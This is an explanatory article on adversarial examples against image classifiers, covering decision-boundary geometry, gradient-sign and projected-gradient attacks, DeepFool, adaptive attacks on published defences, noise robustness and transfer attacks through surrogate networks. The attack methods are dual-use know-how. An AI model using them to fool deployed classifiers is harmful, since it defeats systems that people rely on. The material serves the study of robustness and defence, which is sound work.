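# Adversarial subspaces and the loss surface around an input: why classifiers misjudge inputs near a decision boundary

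## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into cats, dogs and lorries. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are layered functions whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained classifier get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that changes too faint for a person to notice could alter a network's answer.

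Much of the later work on adversarial examples is geometric. Every input is a point in a space, each class occupies some region of that space, and an adversarial example is a point just across the decision boundary from the original input. Researchers can measure how far the boundary is from an input, in which directions it is close, and how it curves.

### From an image to a decision

A classifier receives a digital image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used throughout this field, has 60,000 colour images in ten categories of common objects, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, 2026). Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale each number to run from 0 to 1. Each image is then a point in a space with 3,072 axes,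 and all possible images of that size fill a cube with sides of length 1. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem this way. The symbol n stands for the number of values in an input, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 784 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

The network turns these n numbers into one score per class. The scores are its *logits*, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. If a classifier's logits for classes A, B and C are 2.9, 1.1 and 0.3, it predicts A. The *softmax* formula converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Here that gives 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06. People usually call the largest of these the network's confidence, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a network with confidence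 0.81 is right 81% of the time.

The *cross-entropy loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. If A is correct, the loss is 0.21, and if C is correct, it is 2.8. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. If the weights are instead held fixed while the input varies, the same formula gives a loss at every point of the input space, and these losses are the heights of the *loss surface* around an input.

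The *logit gap* is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, here 2.9 − 1.1 = 1.8. The gap is zero where two classes tie for first place, and these points form the *decision boundary*. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define a boundary for each pair of classes as the set of points where the two classes' logits are equal. With more than two classes, only part of that set matters for the prediction, because elsewhere a third class may outscore both. An input's *nearest distance*, written d, is the length of the smallest change that moves it across the decision boundary.

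### Measuring the size of a change

Which change is smallest depends on how we measure size. The *Euclidean norm* of a change is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The *maximum norm* is the largest change in any single value. Unless stated otherwise, d is measured with the Euclidean norm.

The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm of a change can differ greatly when n, the number of values in the image, is large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often store 8 bits per value, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image shifts by one such step, the change is invisible to the eye. Its maximum norm is 1/255, about 0.004, and would be the same for an image of any size. Its Euclidean norm is √3,072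 ÷ 255, about 0.22, because the squared changes to all 3,072 values add up.

Whether 0.22 is a lot depends on where the boundary is. Paiton and colleagues measured this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using a search for the closest misclassified point. An ordinarily trained network had an accuracy of 95% on unchanged images. Changes of Euclidean length 0.1 cut that to 51%, changes of length 0.25 to 2%, and at length 0.5 nothing survived. A change of length 0.25, if one spread it evenly, would move each value by little more than a single 8-bit step. (The changes that the search finds need not be even, so this is only a sense of scale.)

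Public comparisons of robustness set a fixed limit, or budget, on the size of an attacker's change. RobustBench, a leaderboard of defended models, began with the maximum and Euclidean norms because researchers study those most. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists RobustBench's CIFAR-10 budgets as 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. These are not equivalent, since an attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 makes a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget.

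### A linear classifier by hand

For one kind of classifier, anyone with a pencil can compute d exactly. In a linear classifier each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three classes:

- score of A = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 1
- score of B = x₁ − x₂ + 1
- score of C = −4x₁ − 3x₂ + 4.2

At (0.6, 0.5) these equal 2.9, 1.1 and 0.3, the logits used above. Subtracting B from A gives the gap between them, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, which is 1.8 at this point.

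The *gradient* of that gap is the list of rates at which it changes as each input grows, here (3, 4). Its Euclidean length is √(9 + 16) = 5. The gap rises fastest in the direction of the gradient and falls fastest in the opposite direction, by 5 per unit of distance. The distance to the tie with B is therefore 1.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36, and the tie is at (0.384, 0.212), where A and B both score 1.172. Lowering x₁ alone would take a distance of 0.6, and moving in the direction (4, −3) leaves the gap unchanged because the effects of the two inputs cancel.

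*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the rule that, for a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest distance from an input to the decision boundary is the difference between the two class scores divided by the length of the gradient of that difference.

With a third class, we have to check the distance to each rival. The gap between A and C is larger, at 2.6, but its gradient is (8, 6), with length 10, so the tie with C is only 2.6 ÷ 10 = 0.26 away. C has the lowest score but the nearest boundary, so d for this input is 0.26. This is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the smallest ratio of gap to gradient length over all rivals. In the maximum norm, the gap is divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead of its Euclidean length, which gives 2.6 ÷ 14, or about 0.19, for C.

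A classifier's confidence does not by itself determine how far an input is from the decision boundary. Multiplying every score in the example by ten also multiplies the gaps and the gradients by ten, so their ratios don't change and d is still 0.26. But the softmax confidence rises from 0.81 to almost exactly 1.

A neural network's gradient differs from point to point, so dividing the gap by the gradient's length only estimates the distance to the boundary. The estimate is better the closer the score surface is to linear between the input and the boundary. DeepFool, the algorithm named in the 2015 paper's title, repeats the linear calculation. It computes the gradients, steps to where the boundary would be if the scores were linear, and recomputes from there until the class changes.

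### How a gradient-based attack works

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which backpropagation computes. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. An attacker can use this *input gradient* to see whether slightly raising each of the n input values would increase or decrease the loss, and how strongly.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack that moves each input value by the full budget, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in the input gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, no change within the same maximum-norm budget does more damage. They trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unchanged digits and 99% after an attack with a budget of 0.25 per pixel. A change of that size is visible, but people still read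 the digits without trouble.

Neural networks are not linear, so stronger attacks take many small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard version of this approach. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step that raises the loss. If the new point is outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point, then computes a new gradient and repeats.

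Other attacks, such as DeepFool, set no fixed limit on the size of the change and look for the shortest one that changes the classifier's output. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed changes averaging 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length, against 12% for the one-step sign attack. This comparison somewhat favors DeepFool because it uses the Euclidean norm, while the sign attack is designed for the maximum norm. DeepFool also does not reliably find the minimum. The shortest possible change ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that DeepFool's changes typically overshoot the boundary and meet it at some other angle.

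When researchers use an attack to estimate the distance d from an input to a neural network's decision boundary, the result is an upper bound on d. A successful attack proves that the boundary is at least that close, but the boundary may be closer in a direction that the attacker missed.

### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence puts the attack inside the training procedure. Mądry and colleagues write it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the permitted change to each input that produces the highest loss, and the outer problem is to find the weights that minimise the average of those losses. In practice, each training step first runs an attack on every image in the current batch, using the current weights. It then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original, correct labels. The attack starts afresh against the new weights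 for the next batch.

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a simpler form of adversarial training, giving equal weight to clean images and to images altered by their one-step attack. On MNIST, this cut a network's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. In control runs that used random changes of the same size per pixel, the error rate stayed between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from choosing the changes rather than making them at random.

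Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the input but does not remove it. Paiton and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network kept 80% accuracy under perturbations of length 0.25 and 65% at length 0.5, compared with 2% and 0% for an ordinary network. At length 2, its accuracy fell to 3%. It also did worse on unchanged images, with 91% accuracy against the ordinary network's 95%. Bunzel found a similar drop across CIFAR-10 models defended against the 8/255 budget, whose clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points below that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The most robust defended model reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack.

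Adversarial training does not prove that any particular input is safe from attack, because its inner search for the worst change is approximate. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

### Adaptive attacks

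If an attack fails, the decision boundary may be far from the input, or the attack may have been the wrong one. An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks against thirteen published defences and cut the accuracy of every one well below the original claim. Nearly all of these defences had already faced attacks that their inventors considered adaptive.

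One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested replaces a standard component of the network with a function that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then make the scores jump, so the input gradient is no longer a useful guide for an attacker. Attacks that follow the gradient fail, which makes the network look robust, but Tramèr and colleagues still found adversarial examples. They advise choosing a loss that actually rises as the attack gets closer to success, trying several ways of maximising it (including some that need no gradient), and not expecting one recipe to fit every defence. The same caution applies to detectors of adversarial examples, since an attacker can try to fool the detector as well.

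### Random noise and chosen changes

An input can also be changed at random rather than by choice. Gaussian noise changes each value in the input by a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, called the *noise scale* and written σ (sigma), is roughly the size of a typical change to one value.

Szegedy and colleagues compared chosen changes with Gaussian noise on MNIST, using a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They measured the size of a chosen change as the root-mean-square change per pixel, which can be compared directly with σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Chosen changes averaging 0.058 were enough to make the network misclassify every one of its training images. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise with σ = 0.3, about five times as large, caused a 5% error rate.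 Digits under noise with σ = 1 are hard for a person to read, but about half of them still received the right label.

A classifier can give an input the same class after large random noise is added to all its values, yet give it a different class after a far smaller, deliberately chosen change.

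## Close in a few directions, far in most

When an input has many values, as an image does, a flat decision boundary is enough to make a classifier stable under large random noise but vulnerable to a small chosen change. The boundary does not have to fold around the input or form small pockets near it.

### Distance along a random direction

Suppose the boundary near some input is a flat surface at distance d. The shortest way across follows the surface's *normal*, the direction at right angles to it. Only the part of a movement along the normal brings the input closer to the boundary. If a direction of length 1 has a component c along the normal, each unit moved that way brings the input c units closer, so it crosses after a distance of d/c.

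In two dimensions, most directions have a fairly large c. For example, a direction at 45° to the normal has c = 0.71 and crosses the boundary after 1.4d. In n dimensions, the squares of a direction's n components add up to 1. For a random direction, these squares are equal on average, so each averages 1/n. The typical size of c is therefore 1/√n, and the crossing comes after about d√n.

A typical random change has to reach length 28d to cross a boundary on MNIST and 55d on CIFAR-10, where d is the distance to the nearest boundary. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the length is 388d, because networks usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours, or 150,528 values. In Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network, nearly half the CIFAR-10 images had a boundary within 0.1. If d is 0.1, a typical random change has to reach length 5.5 to cross, which means altering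 each value by about 0.1.

The crossing distance is typically around d√n, but it varies widely. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never cross it. If the input can move either way along a random line, the median crossing distance on CIFAR-10 is 82d. Only about one random direction in 70 million reaches the boundary within 10d. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically makes an angle of 89° with the normal, so it runs almost parallel to the boundary.

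### The best direction in a random subspace

An attacker may be able to choose a direction, but only from a limited set. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call this middle case between pure chance and free choice *semi-random noise*. They draw m random directions and take the subspace these span, which contains every change that can be built by adding multiples of them. They then look for the shortest change in that subspace that crosses the boundary. With m = 1, the attacker is limited to a single random line, and with m = n, where n is the input's dimension, the attacker can choose any direction.

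For a flat boundary, the best direction in the subspace is the one closest to the normal, which is the direction of the normal's projection onto the subspace. The squared length of a unit normal is spread equally, on average, over all n dimensions, so its projection onto a random m-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of m/n. The best direction therefore crosses the boundary after about d√(n/m). If an attacker is limited to a random 1% of the dimensions, the change needed is about 10d, ten times longer than with all of them, and on a photograph that can still be too faint to notice.

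Fawzi and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the crossing distance, each equal to d√(n/m) times a factor that depends on m and on the accepted risk of failure. At the setting they use for their plots, both factors are within about 15% of 1 once m reaches 250. For a single random direction, the bounds are much looser, at about 0.3 and 33 times d√n. Some looseness is unavoidable there because a random line can be almost parallel to the boundary.

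Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues add a condition on curvature. At each point of the boundary, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it. R is the smallest radius of these balls over all points and both sides, and the curvature is 1/R. Their proof requires R to be at least 5d × n/m, times a constant that approaches 1 for large subspaces.

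The ratio n/m comes from a rough estimate of the effect of curvature. To reach the boundary inside the subspace, the input must move about d√(n/m), nearly all of it sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a surface with radius of curvature R departs from its flat approximation by about s²/2R. The departure here is about d²n/2mR, which is small compared with d only if R is much larger than dn/2m. The same boundary can therefore be flat enough for the rule to hold in a large subspace but too curved for it to hold along a single random line. R must be well above 50d when m is 1% of n, and well above 1,500d for one random direction on CIFAR-10.

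With several classes, the condition applies separately to the boundary between the predicted class and each nearby rival class, because the overall boundary has sharp corners where two rivals meet, even in a linear classifier. The proof leaves out rivals whose boundaries are too far away to matter.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four networks, one each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace, found the shortest crossing inside it and the shortest crossing anywhere, and divided the ratio of the two by √(n/m), so a result of 1 would match the rule exactly. When m was a quarter of n, the averages were between 1.00 and 1.01. When m was a hundredth of n, they were between 1.04 and 1.10. On the CIFAR-10 network, this meant that the boundary was roughly 11d away along the best direction in a random subspace of about 31 dimensions,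 compared with the predicted 10d.

Both distances in that ratio are upper bounds from an approximate search related to DeepFool. If the search overshoots by a similar factor in each case, the errors cancel, so the ratio can agree well even when both distances are too large. The comparison also goes no lower than a hundredth of n, so it does not cover single random directions, where curvature matters most. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary but did not measure R. In those slices, the boundary looked nearly flat except at the corners between classes.

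In one demonstration, they built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with n/m equal to 228. By the flat rule, the boundary should be about 15d away within this subspace. They found a combination of these words, too faint to see in the picture, that made the network classify a "potflower" as a "pineapple". They acknowledge that the subspace was not truly random, but the rule for random subspaces still seemed to hold approximately.

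All of this can happen with only one close direction. A flat boundary has just one, its normal, which has a nonzero projection onto almost every subspace. Counting the separate close directions in a real network takes other measurements.

### Noise from a ball

How often does random noise of a given length cross the boundary? Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, answer this for noise that is equally likely to land anywhere inside a ball of radius r around the input. If the boundary is flat and at distance d, with r at least as large as d, their Theorem 1 is

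share of noise that crosses ≤ ½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

The proof compares volumes. The boundary slices a cap off the ball, and the share of noise that crosses the boundary is the cap's share of the ball's volume. By Pythagoras, the flat face of the cap is a disc of radius √(r² − d²). The cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with the same centre and radius as the disc. In n dimensions, a ball's volume grows as the nth power of its radius, so this half-ball has ½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2) of the original ball's volume, which is the bound.

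The exponent n/2, which is 1,536 on CIFAR-10, makes the bound very small. For r = 5d, the bracket is 0.96 and the bound is about 3 in 10²⁸. For r = 10d, the bracket is 0.99 and the bound is about 1 in 10⁷, while the exact share is about seven times smaller. In so many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so noise from a ball of radius 10d nearly always has a length very close to 10d.

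Sutton and colleagues compared attacks to random noise on four image datasets. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They did the same for Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and for six classes from a German traffic sign dataset. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, trained on all 1,000 classes.

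For each image that a network classified correctly, the attack computed the gradient of the loss once and moved the image in that direction. It tried 256 evenly spaced lengths up to 5 and kept the shortest one that changed the class. If any length worked, 2,000 noisy copies of the image were made, each by adding a random change from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of the attack's length. An image counted as flipped if at least one noisy copy changed class.

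The table gives their results on test images. Each figure is the median over a series of class pairs, except those for ImageNet. The last three columns are shares of the images that were open to attack.

| Images | n | Accuracy | Open to attack | Flipped at 2× | Flipped at 5× | Flipped at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
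| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.52% | 97.07% | near 0 | near 0 | 1.4% |

The rates varied widely around these medians from task to task. At ten times the attack's length, the CIFAR-10 rates ranged from about 5% for deer against horses to 59% for dogs against lorries. An image that changed class under some noise usually kept its class under most of it. One picture of a cat, which the attack misclassified with a change of length 1.94, changed class in 83 of 2,000 noisy copies at length 19.4, and one picture of an aeroplane did so in 4 of 2,000.

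Random noise thus does far less damage than a deliberately chosen change. It also does less damage on ImageNet than on the smaller images, and Sutton and colleagues suggest this may be because ImageNet images have many more dimensions. They conclude that the boundary is close to an image "only in one or a few specific adversarial directions".

### The gap between the bound and the measurements

The measured rates are nonetheless far higher than a flat boundary at the attack's length would allow. Sutton and colleagues tested 2,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image. With noise ten times as long as the attack, at most 0.02% of images should have a copy that flips, but they measured 40.57%. With noise five times as long, the limit is less than 1 in 10²⁴, but they measured 2.57%. They present the experiments as agreeing with the theory, which is fair for the general pattern, but they do not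 discuss this gap.

One possible cause is that the attack overestimates d. The attack follows a single gradient in a straight line, and Sutton and colleagues call the length it finds an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. The bound in their theorem is so steep that a moderate overestimate of d changes it enormously. If the boundary near the cat is flat, a crossing rate of 83 in 2,000 implies a distance of 0.61, about a third of the attack's length. For the aeroplane, the same calculation gives 0.20, about half the attack's 0.39.

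The same reasoning applies to the CIFAR-10 rates as a whole. With a flat boundary, an image whose true d is about 0.6 of the attack's length has an even chance of at least one flip at ten times the attack's length. For the same chance at five times the length, the true d has to be about 0.3 of the attack's length, and at twice the length, about 0.12. So the rates in the table would be consistent with a flat boundary if the attack overshot by a factor of 1.6 or more on roughly 40% of images, by a factor of 3 on a few per cent, and by a factor of 8 on very few. Errors of this size are believable for an attack that uses the gradient only once.

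For a small number of images, the attack's length certainly overestimates d, the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also tried noise no longer than the attack, and it flipped 0.26% of the test images in the bird-versus-cat task and 1.84% in one of the traffic-sign tasks. No change shorter than d can cross the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape, so the true d for those images must be smaller than the attack's length. The spacing of the attack lengths they tried may partly explain the overestimate, since the shortest was about 0.02 and any image closer to the boundary than that would get too large a value.

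Curvature could also contribute. If the boundary bends toward the input on several sides, or if a second piece of it lies in another direction, random noise will cross it more often than it would cross one flat surface. Sutton and colleagues prove a more general theorem for uneven boundaries, in which the limit on crossings loosens as the surface gets steeper. Their experiments do not measure the boundary's shape, so they cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of an overestimated d. Running a stronger attack on the same images would help, because any gap that remained once d was accurate would have to come from the boundary's shape.

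Overestimation looks like the larger cause of the CIFAR-10 figures, since it certainly occurs and an ordinary amount would be enough to explain them. The case is weaker for ImageNet, where an image would have an even chance of flipping at ten times the attack's length only if its true d were less than a tenth of the attack's length, and 1.4% to 2.5% of images flipped.

### Why Gaussian noise crosses so often

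The component of Gaussian noise along the normal follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. The noise crosses a flat boundary when that component exceeds d. This has probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below t. When σ = d, the probability is 16%. This seems at first to contradict the results above, since noise from a ball of radius 5d practically never crosses.

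The two results measure the size of the noise differently. The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, while the Euclidean length of the noise across all n values is about σ√n. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = d therefore has a length of about 55d.

| Noise scale σ | Share that crosses a flat boundary | Length of the noise on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 16% | 55d |
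| d/2 | 2.3% | 28d |
| d/3 | 0.13% | 18d |
| 0.18d | about 1.5 in 10⁸ | 10d |

Gaussian noise and noise from a ball cross the boundary about equally often when they have the same length. At a length of 10d, both rarely cross. At a radius of 55d, the ball theorem gives an upper bound of 30% on the share of noise that crosses, well above the actual 16%. For a flat boundary and a large n, the share depends only on the ratio of d√n to the length of the noise.

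Sutton and colleagues argue that any method that looks for adversarial weakness by adding random noise needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. This is true if the length of the noise stays a fixed multiple of d as n grows, but not if σ stays a fixed multiple of d, because the crossing probability Φ(−d/σ) then doesn't depend on n. They note that noise with a fixed maximum change per value grows in length as √n. Randomized smoothing, which certifies a radius from the classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input, uses a fixed σ.

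Sutton and colleagues also give a made-up example in which noise of fixed length keeps crossing the boundary however large n becomes. They spread two classes evenly through the two halves of a ball, with the boundary along the flat face between them. In high dimensions, most of a half-ball's volume lies near its flat face, at a distance d of about 1/√n. The product d√n therefore stays roughly constant, and so does the share of noisy points that cross. Separating the halves by a fixed gap makes that share fall exponentially with n. Random noise therefore misses the boundary only when ordinary inputs lie some distance from it. That distance can be small, so a classifier with a modest margin can look much more stable under noise than under attack.

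### From errors in noise back to the nearest distance

If Φ(−d/σ) gives the error rate from the distance, the same formula gives the distance from the error rate. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use it in this direction. For a flat boundary and an error rate μ under noise of scale σ,

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away. On CIFAR-10 the noisy copies themselves are about 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far. With only three input values they would be about 0.17 away, closer than the boundary. A rare error under heavy noise therefore implies a very close boundary in high dimensions, and Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are no nearer than one should expect from the mistakes that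 networks make in noise.

To test this, they found the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each test image. They then searched for the nearest misclassified point with projected gradient descent, the many-step attack. If the boundary is flat, that point should be 2.33σ away from the image. The networks included ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, others trained on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most measurements were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with its boundary farther away than its errors in noise suggested.

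The search in this test stopped at a distance of 1, so the comparison provides little evidence about images whose boundary is farther away. The plotted points are medians over groups of 50 images, which smooth out individual failures. The attack again gives only an upper bound on d.

The distance implied by the error rate in noise is close to the distance found by an attack for some images but not for others. For one CIFAR-10 image, an error rate of about 1.7% at σ = 0.05 implies a distance of 0.11, and the attack found an error at 0.12. For another, 0.21% of noisy copies at σ = 0.04 were classified as "frog", which implies a distance of 0.115, but the attack reached that class at 0.159. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081 for this image, which doesn't fit the error rate it reports.) For an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle",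 which implies a distance of 0.25, but the attack reached that class at 0.19.

But when Ford and colleagues let the attack on the panda aim for any class, it reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary were flat and that close, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. The paper does not report how many copies were classified as indris, so it is unclear whether the formula fails here. Even so, errors toward one class do not show how near another class is.

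They also found a nearby error using only random noise. For the CIFAR-10 image with the 1.7% error rate, they averaged many noisy copies that the network got wrong. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the network still got it wrong. This should happen if the boundary is flat, because every one of these copies has moved past it in the direction of the normal. Averaging keeps that shared component, while the rest of the noise, which points a different way in each copy, mostly cancels.

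### What errors in noise prove without a flat boundary

Ford and colleagues also give a result that holds for a boundary of any shape. It follows from the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which implies that, for a given error rate under Gaussian noise, a flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as any shape can. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

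This guarantee applies to the noisy copies but not necessarily to the original image, which could be farther from any error. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance from noisy copies to errors for five networks, using 1,000 copies of each test image, and found it close to the theoretical maximum. Adversarial training increased this distance on CIFAR-10 mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, and there was little room to increase it in any other way.

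An adversarially trained MNIST network is an exception to the link between errors in noise and vulnerability to small attacks. It resists small changes in the maximum norm, but in noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise altered a fifth of the pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the digits being nearly black and white, which lets a network learn to round each pixel up or down. Rounding erases small changes but turns larger ones into full switches between black and white, so the decision boundary can no longer be treated as flat.

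If errors in noise are linked to nearby adversarial examples, training on noisy images should move the boundary farther from the input. Ford and colleagues found a moderate effect of this kind. Training with noise increased both the distance to the boundary and the noise level σ at which a network reached a 1% error rate. It helped more with noise than with attacks, while the opposite held for adversarial training.

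Sutton and colleagues found less benefit from training on noise, using two-class CIFAR-10 networks and noise of length up to 32. For aeroplanes against cars, the share of test images open to attack fell from 87% to 71%, but accuracy also fell, from 96% to 85%. For cats against deer, accuracy fell from 87% to 80% and the share open to attack rose from 93% to 98%. The average attack in the cat and deer task got longer, but Sutton and colleagues suspect this is partly a selection effect, because a less accurate network misclassifies many of the images near its boundary before any attack, and the average excludes those images.

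The results differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Sutton and colleagues counted how many images had any successful attack up to length 5, a limit large enough that the boundary could move outward considerably without changing the count. Noise training also leaves many errors on new noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. With that many errors, the formula for a flat boundary still puts the boundary close to a typical new image.

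## How many directions are close: adversarial subspaces

A flat decision boundary is close to an input in one direction only, along its normal. A curved boundary can be close in many directions, and so can the boundaries with several rival classes. Researchers call the result an *adversarial subspace*, but they use this name for four different things:

- a connected region of misclassified points near an input
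- a set of orthogonal directions (each at right angles to all the others) that each reach the boundary within a fixed budget
- a fixed subspace that contains every change an attacker is allowed to make
- the surroundings of an adversarial example, as described by the *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) of the data near it

The dimension of a connected region of errors is uninformative because it always equals the input dimension n. A network's scores change continuously with the input, so any point past the boundary is surrounded by a small n-dimensional ball of misclassified points. Even the far side of a single flat boundary is one connected region. A large region of errors therefore shows that adversarial examples are not isolated points, but it doesn't show how many directions lead there within a small distance.

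### Counting directions within a budget

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, count the orthogonal directions in which a perturbation changes the classifier's output. Their construction shows that even a flat boundary can have many such directions if the perturbation budget is larger than d, the distance from the input to the nearest boundary.

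Two directions at 45° to the normal, one on either side of it, are perpendicular, and each crosses a flat boundary after 1.41d. Raising the budget from d to 1.41d therefore increases the number of mutually perpendicular directions that succeed from one to two.

In general, suppose the budget is k times d. A direction of length 1 succeeds if its component along the normal is at least 1/k. For any set of orthogonal directions, the squares of these components add up to at most 1, so at most k² of the directions can succeed. We can reach this limit by choosing k² orthogonal directions that each have a component of exactly 1/k along the normal. A budget of 5d allows 25 directions and a budget of 10d allows 100, as long as the input has that many dimensions.

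Tramèr and colleagues apply this to networks by treating the loss as linear near the input. They compute the loss gradient and guess how much the loss has to rise for the class to change. This determines how many orthogonal directions should succeed within the budget, and they build that many, each with the same component along the gradient. They try every direction on the network and count the ones that cause an error. Because they don't know the required rise beforehand, they repeat this for several values and keep the value that produces the most errors.

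An attack on a fully connected MNIST network, with a Euclidean budget of 5, found an average of 44.28 successful directions per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of an image's successful directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the network 99% of the time.

The shape implied by that 99% depends on how the mixtures were weighted, which the paper does not report. Every mixture with positive weights reaches a flat boundary at least as early as the separate directions do. If the weights could also be negative, only about one mixture in six would reach it within the budget, because many would lead away from the boundary. If the paper used only positive weights, the region it found is better described as a cone than as a subspace, since a subspace contains the reverse of each of its directions.

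For a flat boundary, 44 directions within a budget of 5 would mean that the distance d to the boundary is about 0.75. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the gradient on an MNIST network of similar design, which would allow only 9 directions. The numbers differ partly because the count depends on 1/d², so a few images very close to the boundary raise the average count a lot.

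Another reason is that the directions are not exactly orthogonal. The method clips altered pixels that fall outside the allowed range of 0 to 1, which changes the direction of the perturbation. Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions was exactly orthogonal after clipping. Directions less than 90 degrees apart can share a component that carries them across the boundary, so the limit of k² no longer applies to them.

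The count also depends heavily on the search method. Tramèr and colleagues found 2.58 adversarial directions on average with a method that stays within the region where the network is exactly linear. Another method took the best direction according to the gradient and curvature of the loss at the input, then looked for the best direction at right angles to it. The second direction was never adversarial, so the average was 1.00. One would expect this near a flat boundary, where the first direction lies along the normal and any direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary.

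### Why the count matters for transfer

An adversarial example *transfers* if it was made on one network but also fools another. An attacker who can't inspect a network can train a similar one, make adversarial examples on it, and use them against the original. Tramèr and colleagues argue that two networks' adversarial subspaces are more likely to overlap when those subspaces have more dimensions.

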